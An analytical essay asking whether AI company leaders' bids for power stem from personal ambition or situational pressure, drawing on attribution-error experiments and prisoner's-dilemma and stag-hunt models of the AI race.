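# Personal ambition or pressure of circumstances: how to interpret leaders who seek power

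## What it means to explain a bid for power by the person or by the situation

Explaining a leader's bid for power means working out how much of it came from the leader and how much from the position the leader held. Personal causes include ambition, vanity and a sense of mission, while situational causes include rivals who may move first, investors who expect growth, and the demands of an office. If the cause lies in the person, a board or an electorate can look for somebody else, but if it lies in the position, the replacement will probably do much the same.

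The heads of the leading AI companies are a current case. In autumn 2026, two writers read the same book about them and drew different explanations from it. *The AGI Chronicles*, by the technology journalist Kevin Roose, is a history of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence in most respects. In *How to think about the AI gods*, written for the news site Axios, Jim VandeHei (2026) condensed the book and Roose's interviews into three character sketches. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is "the survivalist", who believes that he is building something like the atomic bomb and must finish it before reckless people do. Sam Altman of OpenAI is "the seller", who wants to be biggest and fastest, though VandeHei cannot tell why. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is "the scientist". VandeHei assumes that each man's motives help to explain his company's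 strategy.

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says he had read a review copy a few weeks earlier. He was struck by the rivalry among Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom thinks the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen calls the result "standard competition" with unusually high stakes. He judges any theory of these men by whether it explains their spending on computing power, which costs real money and was still growing in September 2026 amid much talk of a pause.

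VandeHei, a journalist, emphasizes the characters involved, while Cowen, an economist, emphasizes the market. This is roughly what Fred Greenstein would have predicted in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). He observed that journalists and untrained undergraduates readily explain politics by the psychology of the people in it, while most political scientists hesitate to, and he thought his colleagues were missing something. But each writer also uses the other kind of explanation. VandeHei describes Hassabis as a purist whom others have forced into a race he didn't want, which is a claim about pressure. Cowen sees plenty of ego, and he thinks each chief sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won. The two writers hardly disagree about what happened. They disagree about what would have happened with other people in charge, and describing the same events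 in more detail won't settle that.

### Describing the conduct without a motive

Power-seeking conduct is any act that raises a leader's control over people, resources or decisions, whatever its motive or cause. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, similarly used the phrase "structurally power-seeking" to describe people who work on AI safety, a group to which he was sympathetic. He meant only that they tend to do things that significantly increase their power, such as raising a lot of money or gaining influence in governments. He said this did not make them selfish or even mistaken. His definition does not include a claim that some structure causes the behaviour, though the word "structurally" can suggest one. He also conceded that nobody gets anything done without some power-seeking, so the useful question about a given leader is how much control an act adds, and over whom.

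Three forms of the conduct come up again and again: gathering control, racing competitors and courting governments.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a good example of gathering control, because the amounts are exact. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders will hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving outside investors with 49.9% however much stock they buy. But each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the special share, so Amodei cannot direct it alone, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of the design to Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. The use of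 similar devices by such different people and institutions is some reason to look beyond temperament, though not a strong one, since founders who share an appetite for control would also copy each other's devices.

Racing covers whatever a leader does to get ahead of competitors or avoid falling behind them, including the spending that Cowen watches. A leader can call for slowing down and still be racing. Ruth Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies must slow their most powerful models, but the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry acting, not on Anthropic alone. Altman similarly argued for pacing the work, and both men's companies kept competing.

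Accepting a president's invitation reveals little about anyone's character. NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* describes a luncheon that President Trump, who holds that "whoever wins AI, wins", gave for Altman, Amodei, Musk and the Nvidia chief Jensen Huang. A company that courts a government by bringing its own draft law to legislators shows more initiative. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #191* that Anthropic had been doing this in Congress, with a text weaker than a bill already in circulation.

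Heads of state take over appointments that used to belong to others, outbuild a foreign rival, and bargain for the support of other governments.

### Two counterfactual questions

A disposition is the set of lasting motives, convictions and traits that a person brings to any post. A situational incentive is a reward or penalty that would push most people in the same position towards the same act. A role is the set of expectations and duties attached to a post, whoever holds it. Greenstein notes that scholars commonly use "role" for both what others expect of the office-holder and what the office-holder expects of himself. Only other people's expectations belong to the situation, so a president's own idea of what presidents are for counts as part of his disposition.

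Discretion is the room a leader has to act differently without losing the post or the organisation. When leaders have almost none, all those who stay in the post act alike, so an observer can learn very little about their character from what they do.

Asking whether the person or the situation explains a bid for power raises two counterfactual questions. Would another person in the same position have made the bid, and would this person have made it in a different position? Greenstein recommends imagining how other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. He cautions that this tests whether the leader's personal characteristics were dispensable, not whether the leader was.

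The two questions are independent of each other, so there are four possible results.

| Would another person in this seat have done it? | Would this person have done it in another seat? | What explains the act |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The seat was enough |
| No | Yes | The person was enough |
| Yes | Yes | Either was enough |
| No | No | It took this person in this seat |

People who argue about leaders tend to forget the lower half of the table, where both answers are yes or both are no. A toy calculation shows how these cases arise. Let's say an act happens once the push from the person and the push from the seat add up to at least 10, and an ordinary person and an ordinary seat each supply 3. If a leader and a seat each supply 8, an ordinary person in that seat would reach 11 and act, and so would the leader in an ordinary seat. Both answers are yes, so proof that the seat was enough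 does not show that the leader lacked ambition. If the leader and the seat each supply 6, they reach 12 together and the act happens. Replacing either one with an ordinary counterpart lowers the total to 9, so both answers are no. The figures are invented, and simple addition is crude because some seats may magnify a trait that would have no effect elsewhere (psychologists call this an interaction of person and situation).

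Seen this way, VandeHei and Cowen could both be right about the same purchase of computing power. Amodei has long been preoccupied with dangerous technology, and VandeHei reports that he used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. He might have tried to get hold of such a technology even from a post at a university or a ministry, and any other chief executive of Anthropic might also have bought the chips.

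Both questions are vague. "Another person" might mean an adult picked at random or someone who had a realistic chance of getting the job. The answers can differ, since the people who compete for such jobs may be unusually ambitious to begin with. If every plausible candidate would have done the same, the job explains why this leader acted no differently from the others, but ambition may still be part of the reason they all would have done it.

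"This seat" is also hard to define when the leader built it. Amodei founded Anthropic with six others in 2021, and the founders' special share will help determine how much investors can demand of them from now on. Greenstein observed that a skilled actor changes the surrounding conditions, so an analyst who takes those conditions as given will underestimate the individual. For a founder, it makes sense to ask the questions twice, once about the act and once about the earlier decision to set up the seat that way.

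### Three kinds of personal motive

Personal motives for seeking power need not be greedy. At least three can lead to the same conduct: wanting power for its own sake, believing it is safest in one's own hands, and distrusting particular rivals.

When most people call a leader power-hungry, they mean that the leader wants power as an end in itself, rather than as a tool. John Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, writes that Hassabis seems uninterested in money or power except as a means to his scientific project. That is an impression, and VandeHei, who describes Hassabis as scrambling to regain lost glory, has a somewhat different one. In principle, we can tell the two motives apart when the project could succeed with less power or under someone else, because a leader who wants power as a tool can then give it up, while one who wants it for itself will find a reason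 to keep it.

Altman has described the desire for power in a way that makes it look less personal. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that, after an alleged arson attack on his home in April 2026, he wrote that the technology has a "ring of power" quality which "makes people do crazy things". If the chance to control AGI would tempt almost anyone, then the desire comes from the situation rather than from the leaders' own characters. Altman is not a neutral witness, but this explanation could be right.

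Roose attributes a different motive to Amodei, the conviction that power is safest in his own hands. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he traces this conviction to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep it secret, and when that failed urged the American government to build the bomb before the Nazis could. Roose insists that the argument is sincere and not a marketing stunt. Cowen believes Amodei's competitors are sincere too. If Cowen is right, several people each believe that power is safest in their own hands, and at most one of them can be correct.

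A leader can think himself quite ordinary and still be alarmed at which rival might win. VandeHei says that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman. In November 2026, Madison Mills (2026) reported a new dispute in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. It concerned a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to highly capable AI systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. NDTV reports that Altman called any surrender of human judgment to AI models "a real safety issue". Either side may be sincere and also enjoy the damage to a competitor.

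A leader's distrust counts as a disposition only if the leader would also be distrustful in other posts. If anyone in the same post would come to distrust these rivals after watching what they do, the situation explains the distrust.

We would expect leaders with different motives to accept different terms. Suppose that governments offered to take joint control of the most powerful systems, on terms that bound every company equally. A leader who distrusts his rivals should be relieved. One convinced of his own superior judgment would want to keep a deciding voice, and one with an appetite for power would resist, or agree and then stall. An interviewer came close to putting this to Amodei in September 2026, in an exchange quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei said he would to "the right combination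 of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Pressed on whether he would hand over the company, he retreated to "some kind of oversight" or joint governance. His worry about any single holder sounds like distrust and his retreat sounds more like conviction, but a man with a plain appetite for power could have said the same things without giving anything up.

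### Causing, excusing and justifying

Knowing exactly why a leader acted doesn't settle whether the act was right or whether the leader is to blame. Explaining an act means saying what caused it. Excusing it means granting that it was wrong but arguing that the leader deserves less blame, usually because the leader had little discretion. Justifying it means arguing that it was right, or at least permissible.

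Explaining why a leader acted often doesn't settle whether the act was justified, since a vain leader may do something that badly needed doing and a sincere one may do something indefensible. Roose keeps the two questions separate when he vouches for Amodei's sincerity but declines to say whether Amodei's argument is correct. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people, and that a legitimate democratic process would have started with that decision. This objection concerns justification, so it would not be answered by proof that Amodei's motives were pure or that competition left him no choice.

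Pressure is also a weaker excuse than it first seems. Discretion covers what a leader can do while keeping the post, but a leader can also resign. Umoh applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (staying to change it) to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Chief executives can leave too. The usual reply is that somebody worse would take over. That may well be true, but it justifies the choice to stay rather than excusing it, and it relies on the leader's belief that power is safer in their own hands, which was already in question.

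Observers need to work out the causes of a bid for power before they assign blame, and the order in which they do this matters. They do best to start with their own bias, because people tend to give too much weight to character when they explain what others do (the attribution error). Next, they can consider what rivals would push any leader to do, including when each side's precautions make the other feel less safe (the security dilemma), then pressure from investors and ownership rules, and then the demands of the office itself. After that, it makes sense to compare leaders who held the same position, and the same leader in different positions. Finally, what a leader gave up and the reasons he offered can make some of the remaining explanations more likely than others. Some doubt will remain, but boards and legislatures still have to choose their safeguards.

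## Check the observer's bias towards character

People who hear that a leader has taken more control usually judge the leader's character before they know much about the circumstances. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1960s, mostly under the names "fundamental attribution error" and "correspondence bias". "Correspondence" here means the match an observer assumes between an act and a trait, for example that a man who dominates a meeting must be domineering. Character is often the right explanation, so an experiment to show that people rely on it too much needs a case in which the circumstances are strong and everybody knows them.

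### Opinions written to order

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 psychology students at Duke University a student's 200-word exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Readers who were told that the writer had been free to take either side put the writer who defended Castro at 59.62 and the writer who criticised him at 17.38. Readers who were told that the instructor had dictated the side still put the defender at 44.10 and the critic at 22.87.

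The readers did allow for the instruction, which cut the gap between the two writers by about half. But a reader who thought that any student would have obeyed the instructor should have seen no gap at all. In a second experiment, the essay became a draft speech for a debating team whose adviser had picked the side, and the gap again fell by about half (41.33 for the defender and 23.74 for the critic). Inattention cannot explain the remaining gap, because the readers who judged the defender under orders rated his freedom of choice at an average of 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

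Jones and Harris also asked some of the readers to write an assigned speech themselves before judging anyone else's. This made no systematic difference to the average ratings, although one might expect it to cure the bias.

The second experiment also included writers who only half obeyed. When a debater was told to defend Castro but wrote a balanced speech, readers rated the debater's support for Castro at 33. When debaters were told to attack Castro and did so, readers rated their support at about 24. Readers thus judged the first debater friendlier to Castro, even though that debater had shown some reluctance to defend him and the others had only obeyed. If people judge leaders the same way, a chief executive who delivers half the rapid expansion that investors demand will look hungrier for power than one who stays put as investors ask.

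Some of this can be explained without bias. Jones and Harris pointed out that the writers could have refused, and that they chose their own arguments even when they were assigned a side. A fluent defence of Castro might suggest that the writer had practised it. In a third experiment, which used tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation, the speaker therefore received a list of stock arguments first. Listeners still inferred a good deal about the speaker's views from an assigned speech. On a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against it), they rated a northern speaker at 59.73 if he had been told to defend segregation and at 89.50 if he had been told to oppose it. Jones and Harris expected the difference to disappear only if the speaker was given a finished text to read out. Leaders, like the students, usually have a little more freedom than that, and it seems to be enough for observers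 to read a great deal into what they do.

The experiment has held up better than many from its period. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with volunteers in dozens of countries, and about half replicated. One of the 28 came from a later version of the essay study, by Miyamoto and Kitayama, in which the essays concerned the death penalty and every writer had been told which side to argue. Among 7,197 participants, the average estimate of the writer's real attitude was 10.98 out of 15 for an essay in favour and 4.45 for an essay against. The gap of 1.82 standard deviations is very large for social psychology. Participants also expected the writers to express much the same views if they could talk freely.

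But a bigger sample does not remove every doubt about the design. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, the psychologist Arthur Miller objected that participants assume a researcher wouldn't ask them to judge the essays unless the essays revealed something. Jones and Harris had introduced their study as an attempt to find out whether people can make valid judgments from very limited information. Anyone who believes this will look for clues in the essay, whether the study has 51 participants or 7,197. The replication shows that the inference is very common, but it is harder to say how much of it is a mistake.

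### A position that makes its holder look able

A position can also make the person who holds it seem more able than they are. In *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) randomly assigned students to ask or answer questions in a quiz. The questioners wrote ten hard questions from their own general knowledge, so the contestants had no chance to pick a subject they knew. On average, the contestants answered about four correctly. Contestants and onlookers then rated the questioners as much more knowledgeable than the contestants. The questioners, who knew how much they had left out, rated both sides about the same.

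A chief executive always has some of the advantages of the questioner in a quiz. He decides which results to announce and which subjects to discuss, and his staff brief him before he speaks. An audience that forgets this may think he has unusual foresight, and then readily assume that he has unusual ambitions too.

Other researchers have reproduced the quiz result, but they disagree about what it means. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, suggested that contestants were being modest, because it is bad manners to rate yourself as equal to somebody who has just stumped you. That could account for the contestants' ratings, but it is less convincing for the onlookers, who had nothing to be modest about. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, argue that the onlookers' judgment was reasonable,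 because a person who can write ten hard questions has at least shown that she knows the ten answers, while the contestant has missed roughly six of them. Sumpton and Gregson (1981) also found that the gap nearly vanished when they asked about areas of knowledge that the quiz had not covered. If so, people were not drawing very broad conclusions about anyone's mind. The essays are better evidence for the bias, and the quiz mainly shows how a role controls what observers see.

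### Why the correction fails

*On Cognitive Busyness* (Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, 1988) gives the best-known explanation of why people don't fully allow for pressure they know about. It divides the observer's judgment into three steps. The observer first identifies what the person is doing, then infers a trait from it, and finally corrects that inference for whatever in the situation might have caused the act. The first two steps are quick and take little effort, but the third takes attention, so it is the one that fails when attention is short.

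A reader who learns, for example, that the Anthropic founders keep control through a special share almost immediately forms an impression of controlling people. The reader only later, and with some effort, considers what outside shareholders might do to a company without such a share. If something interrupts the reader before then, the first impression stays.

Gilbert and colleagues tested this on 47 women at the University of Texas, who watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. In five of the clips she looked very anxious. Subtitles gave the topic of each conversation. Half the viewers saw the anxious clips paired with topics that would make most people uncomfortable, such as sexual fantasies or public humiliation. The other half saw only harmless topics, such as world travel. Half of each group also had to memorise the topics. All the viewers then rated how anxious the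 woman was in everyday life, on 13-point scales.

| What viewers had to do | Harmless topics | Embarrassing topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the woman | 10.31 | 7.79 | 2.52 |
| Judge the woman and memorise the topics | 9.28 | 8.88 | 0.40 |

Viewers with a single task judged her less anxious by nature when the topics could explain her nerves. Viewers with two tasks hardly made this allowance, even though their second task was to memorise those topics. They remembered the topics better than the others did (11.79 against 10.30 on a 14-point test), and among them the best memorisers made the least use of what they had memorised. This suggests that better information alone is not enough to correct the bias. A newspaper reader can know that AI companies are under competitive pressure and still not use that knowledge when judging Altman or Amodei.

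The experiment was small, and its key statistical test only just reached the usual threshold. But a second experiment found the same pattern when people listened to a political speech that the speaker had been made to write. This time the listeners were distracted by preparing to act themselves. A board member rehearsing her next question, or a rival planning a reply, is in roughly that position, so the people closest to a power struggle may sometimes judge it less accurately than someone watching at leisure.

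Gilbert's order of steps is not fixed. In a later grant proposal, summarised by Grantome, Gilbert reported new data suggesting that his original model was too rigid. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes an experiment by Douglas Krull (1993), one of Gilbert's two co-authors, in which people were asked to judge the situation instead of the person. They drew conclusions about the situation from the same behaviour. The quick first inference therefore seems to depend on the question the observer is trying to answer, so an observer who asks "What sort of man is Sam Altman?" starts with character.

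What observers can see also affects their explanations. Simply Psychology reports a study by Taylor and Fiske (1975), who seated six observers around two people having a scripted conversation. Everyone heard the same words, but observers gave more credit for setting the tone to the speaker they could see best. Michael Storms (1973) showed people a videotape of their own conversation, filmed from the other person's side. After seeing themselves, they gave more weight to their own character than the onlookers did. Profiles and long interviews show the leader and mostly leave out the investors, rivals and lawyers. VandeHei's sketches of a survivalist, a seller and a scientist may be accurate, but a format that focuses on individuals will produce character sketches whether or not character explains most of what they did.

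### Credit and blame for leaders

People judging leaders are also tempted to see them as the cause of whatever happens to their organisations. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985) called this "the romance of leadership". They compared how often the business press wrote about leadership with how well companies and the economy were doing. They also ran experiments in which people read short accounts of a firm's results and explained them. Participants gave the leader more weight as a cause when the results were very good or very bad, and were readier to consider other causes when the results were moderate.

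This rule is questionable. An extreme result may well reflect an extraordinary leader, but it may equally reflect a boom, a new technology or several pieces of luck at once. AI companies are hard to judge for anyone who follows the rule, because almost everything about them is extreme. An observer who sees billions going into computing power will want to attribute the spending to a leader with equally large ambitions.

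Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez (2001) showed in *The Illusion of Leadership* how the habit can produce a clear mistake. In their game, each player picks a number, and everyone's payment depends partly on the lowest number in the group. All the players do best if everyone picks high, but a high choice loses money if even one other person picks low. Small groups usually cooperate in this game and large ones usually fail, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who picks low. For example, if each player had a 90% chance of picking high, two players would both do so 81% of the time, while ten players would all do so only about 35% of the time.

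After a few rounds, one player chosen at random made a short speech urging the rest to pick high numbers. The large groups still did badly, and their members rated their leaders lower than members of small groups rated theirs. Because the leaders were chosen at random, there was no reason to think the large groups had worse ones. Members blamed their leaders for a failure caused mostly by the size of the group.

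A voluntary slowdown among AI companies could have much the same structure, if one company pressing on is enough to put the others at a disadvantage for holding back. If such a slowdown failed, observers would probably conclude that the chief executives had never meant it. They might be right about one or two of them, but the failure alone would be poor evidence, because the slowdown could also fail if nearly all of them were sincere.

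Both studies concern whether leaders cause results, not why they want power. Someone could overrate a chief executive's influence and still judge his motives fairly. But the two mistakes support each other. If I think a leader controls everything his company does, I will also assume he wanted everything it does.

### When the inference is reasonable

Several psychologists think this view of observers is unfair. Bertram Gawronski (2004) argued that people can overestimate the role of character for different reasons. They may ignore the situation altogether, or they may consider it carefully but misjudge its force because they have a wrong theory about how much such situations affect people. He thought the evidence that people generally overlook situations was weak, even though the tendency to infer traits from constrained behaviour was real.

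The remedy depends on which mistake the observer made. Somebody who ignored the investors needs a reminder and some time to think. More reflection won't help somebody who considered the investors and decided that they cannot push a founder around. That person needs facts about founders and investors.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) took the defence of observers further. They argued that the inference from act to character can be rational when the observer does not know how strong the situation was. The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that a fifth of the people who might run a company have a strong appetite for power, and that all of these would make a certain bid for control whatever the circumstances. The other four fifths would make it only under pressure. Call the chance that the pressure moves one of them *f*. After seeing the bid, the probability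 that this leader has the appetite is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × *f*)

If the pressure would move everyone, *f* is 1 and the answer stays at the observer's initial 20%. But if the observer thinks the pressure was equally likely to be irresistible or to have no force, *f* averages 0.5 and the answer rises to 33%, so the observer has moved towards character without making any error.

The same formula shows how the error arises. Suppose the pressure would move nine out of ten ordinary leaders, so that the right answer is about 22%. An observer who thinks it would move only three out of ten can do the arithmetic correctly and still arrive at 45%, which is twice as damning as it should be. I think this is the most useful way to understand the dispute, because it turns a vague complaint about bias into the question of how many other people would have given way, which can be investigated.

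It is unclear how far this defence justifies the judgments of the readers in the Castro experiments. They could not be certain that every student would obey an instructor, so some inference about the writer's views was fair. But they rated the writer's freedom as very low, and Jones and Harris thought it safe to assume that the readers would have complied too. Without the readers' estimates of how many students would obey, we can't calculate how much of the gap was reasonable.

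The bias also varies between societies, which suggests it is not a fixed feature of the human mind. In Miyamoto and Kitayama's original experiment, American students rated the two essay writers 7.5 points apart, while Japanese students rated them only 2.3 points apart. According to Simply Psychology, Joan Miller (1984) found that American adults explained everyday acts by character more than Indian adults did, but that eight-year-olds in the two countries hardly differed. Morris and Peng (1994) compared newspaper reports of the same murders. English-language papers focused on the killer's temper or disturbed mind, and Chinese-language papers on his relationships and the pressures on him. *A Problem in Theory and More*, a re-analysis of data from *Many Labs 2*, argues that projects designed like that one have serious weaknesses as tests of cultural differences. The newspaper study is probably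 the most relevant to assessing world leaders, since most of us know a foreign president only through reporters who share our habits of explanation.

### What leaders say about themselves

A popular addition to the theory holds that people explain other people's acts by character and their own by circumstances. If this were true in general, leaders would always overstate the pressure on them and observers would always understate it, so one could correct for the bias mechanically by assuming that the truth lies somewhere in between.

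Bertram Malle (2006) pooled 173 published studies of this supposed difference between actors and observers and found an average effect close to zero, between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on how he measured it. The expected difference did appear when the outcome was bad, as people attributed their own behaviour to circumstances more than observers did. It reversed when the outcome was good, as people credited their own character more than observers did. The expected difference also appeared in some narrower conditions, such as when people explained hypothetical events.

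Assessors would therefore be wrong to treat everything leaders say about their circumstances with the same suspicion. Given Malle's result, they would do better to check whether a leader's explanation of a decision changes when the verdict on it changes. A chief executive might call a huge purchase of chips his vision while the share price is rising, then say the competition forced him into it once the bill arrives. One of these explanations may still be true, but we can't tell which from his account alone.

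### The opposite mistake: believing that the leader had no choice

Someone who has just learned about the attribution error can easily overcorrect and explain every leader's seizure of control as a response to pressure. William Pitt the Younger, who would soon hold power for a long time himself, warned the House of Commons in 1783 that necessity was "the plea for every infringement of human freedom".

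Leaders have good reasons to say that circumstances left them no choice. The claim reduces the blame for an unpopular act. It also protects the leader's job, because there is no point in replacing him if anyone in his position would have done the same. And it discourages people from asking for concessions, because they believe he can't make any.

The experiments can mislead us here. In the essay studies, the experimenter told readers that an instructor had dictated the side, which was true within the story, and the readers halved the gap in response. In public life, the person who announces the constraint often benefits from being believed. If merely stating a constraint has that much effect, a leader can get the same effect by claiming to be constrained, even when he isn't.

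VandeHei describes Hassabis as a reluctant racer. That may well be true, but it is also how a chief executive would like a journalist to describe him. The same caution applies to Altman's "ring of power" remark and to Amodei's fear of more reckless builders. The pressure is plausible in all three cases, but it also makes each man's conduct look better.

Still, it would be wrong to dismiss such accounts. In the quiz experiment, only the questioners recognised the advantages of their role, because they knew what the audience could not see. A chief executive likewise knows about threats from investors and offers from rivals that no outsider has heard of. His testimony about the pressure is valuable when, unlike "We had no choice", it contains details that others can check, such as who threatened what and by when.

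A founder who accepted his investors' terms three years ago in return for faster growth may be unable to resist them now, but the pressure excuses him less than it would excuse a successor who inherited it.

### A short procedure for an assessor

None of the research above tested a method for judging presidents or company chiefs. Most participants were students who spent a few minutes judging strangers they had no stake in and knew nothing about beforehand. Even so, the findings suggest a sensible order of work.

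1. Write down the pressures before reading about the person. The list should cover rivals, investors, the law and the duties of the post, and it should exist before the assessor opens a profile or watches an interview. Krull's experiment supports this, since people who set out to judge the situation drew conclusions about the situation. There is some further support from the quiz game. Davies (1985) told some participants beforehand that the questioners had not written the questions themselves, and the bias disappeared. When he told them afterwards, it shrank but survived. Hui and Ip (1989), however, found that telling people afterwards made no difference, so the evidence for putting right a first impression later is mixed.

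2. Put a number on each pressure. For example, how many out of ten people who could plausibly have held this post would have given way? No experiment on leaders shows that this improves judgment. The reason for doing it is that the calculation above depends heavily on *f*, and a guess on paper is one that other people can dispute. The guess should later give way to a real comparison with other leaders in the same position and with this leader in other positions.

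3. Judge the person in a separate sitting, with the list in view and nothing else to do. This follows from the work of Gilbert and colleagues, whose distracted viewers remembered the circumstances and failed to use them. Gilbert's later experiments suggest that people can sometimes make the correction afterwards, when they are no longer busy, so it is worth going back to a verdict that one reached in a hurry.

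4. Swap the name. An assessor who admires Anthropic and distrusts OpenAI should ask whether the same list of pressures would excuse the same act by Altman, and an admirer of OpenAI should do the reverse with Amodei. Jones and Harris found some evidence that people fall back on their own opinions when the act and the circumstances point in different directions. Among the seven readers who judged the defender of Castro under orders in the basic version of the debate experiment, their own views and the views they ascribed to him were almost perfectly correlated (0.93). Seven people are very few. But the correlation disappeared among readers who had first written a speech to order themselves, which is a modest reason to think that imagining oneself under the same instructions makes one less partisan, even though it did not reduce the average bias.

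5. Look for evidence of the pressure that does not come from the leader, and do this most carefully when the act has turned out badly. Those are the cases in which Malle found that people lean towards circumstances when they explain themselves. Contracts, board minutes and the conduct of rivals are better sources than a speech about how hard the decision was.

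## Work out what rivals would push any leader to do

Assessors usually list rivals first among the pressures on a leader. A simple game helps to show how much pressure a rival can put on a leader and what that pressure depends on.

Two companies are developing the same powerful technology. Each can restrain itself, by holding back its strongest systems until it has made them safe, or it can race. Each number is the overall value of an outcome to the leader who is choosing. The same numbers apply to the other leader.

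| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It can happen even if neither leader is greedy, so an observer who sees a company race under these conditions learns almost nothing about its leader.

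Now suppose a new law penalizes racing alone, cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Racing then brings 2 whatever the rival does, while restraint brings 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if not. If the leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint brings 3*p* on average, which is more than 2 only when *p* is above 2/3. A leader who puts the chance at 80% expects 2.4 from restraint and holds back, while one who puts it at 50% expects 1.5 and races.

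The penalty makes winning alone worth less to a leader than a world in which both companies hold back. If he still races, it is because he doubts that the rival will hold back, not because he wants to win alone.

This only works if the payoffs reflect what the leader himself values. A fine that would deter most people may not deter someone who badly wants to be first. Suppose that winning alone gives a leader an extra private pleasure worth *b*. Restraint is then the better choice only when *p* is above 2/(3 − *b*). If *b* is 0.5, he needs to be more than 80% sure that his rival will hold back, and if *b* is 1 or more, restraint is never better, however much he trusts his rival. An ambitious leader with some trust can therefore make the same decision as a modest leader with very little. To tell them apart, an assessor needs to know what each believed about the rival at the time. A leader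 who races even though he is confident that the others will stop has shown that he wants to win.

### Which game the AI companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says AI companies are caught in "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories accept that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from stepping back alone.

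But people would sign such a petition with or without the penalty, because in both versions of the game everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race and dreads being the only one to stop. The penalty changes what a leader would do if he were certain that the others had stopped. Without it, he would race ahead, so he needs someone to punish him for racing, whereas with it he would gladly stop too and needs only good evidence that the others have stopped.

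Researchers disagree about the payoffs of racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and then rejects it. It argues that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, racing is not in the racer's own interest. A leader who races may then be acting on a mistaken belief about his position, and "anyone would have done it" is true only of people who share that belief.

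*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, the players race however large the shared disaster is, contrary to the common assumption that a large enough disaster would frighten everyone into waiting.

The two-company game without the law can illustrate how that could happen. Assume now that if either company races, both lose an amount *D*, because the disaster would hit everyone. A leader who is sure that his rival will race loses *D* whatever he does, so *D* doesn't affect his choice and he races. A leader who thinks the rival might stop does take the disaster into account, and restraint is the better choice for him when *p* is above 2/(*D* + 1), which is 2/3 if *D* is 2 and 1/5 if *D* is 9. In this game, then, a leader can be terrified of the technology and still race if he thinks his rival is likely enough to race.

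The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has taken roughly that position. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In terms of the game, he puts *p* close to zero and the loss from being left behind close to infinity. Given those two beliefs, learning more about the dangers of AI would not change his conclusion.

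### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. People or states with nobody to protect them gather power to feel safe. This makes their neighbours feel less safe, so the neighbours gather power too, and nobody ends up secure. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed enough ships to keep its trade routes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

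Jervis compares this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will wait for it only if he expects the others to wait. The race with the penalty is very similar, and the 2 corresponds to the rabbit. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to suspect him and therefore to run. AI chiefs who publicly question each other's honesty may be having the same effect.

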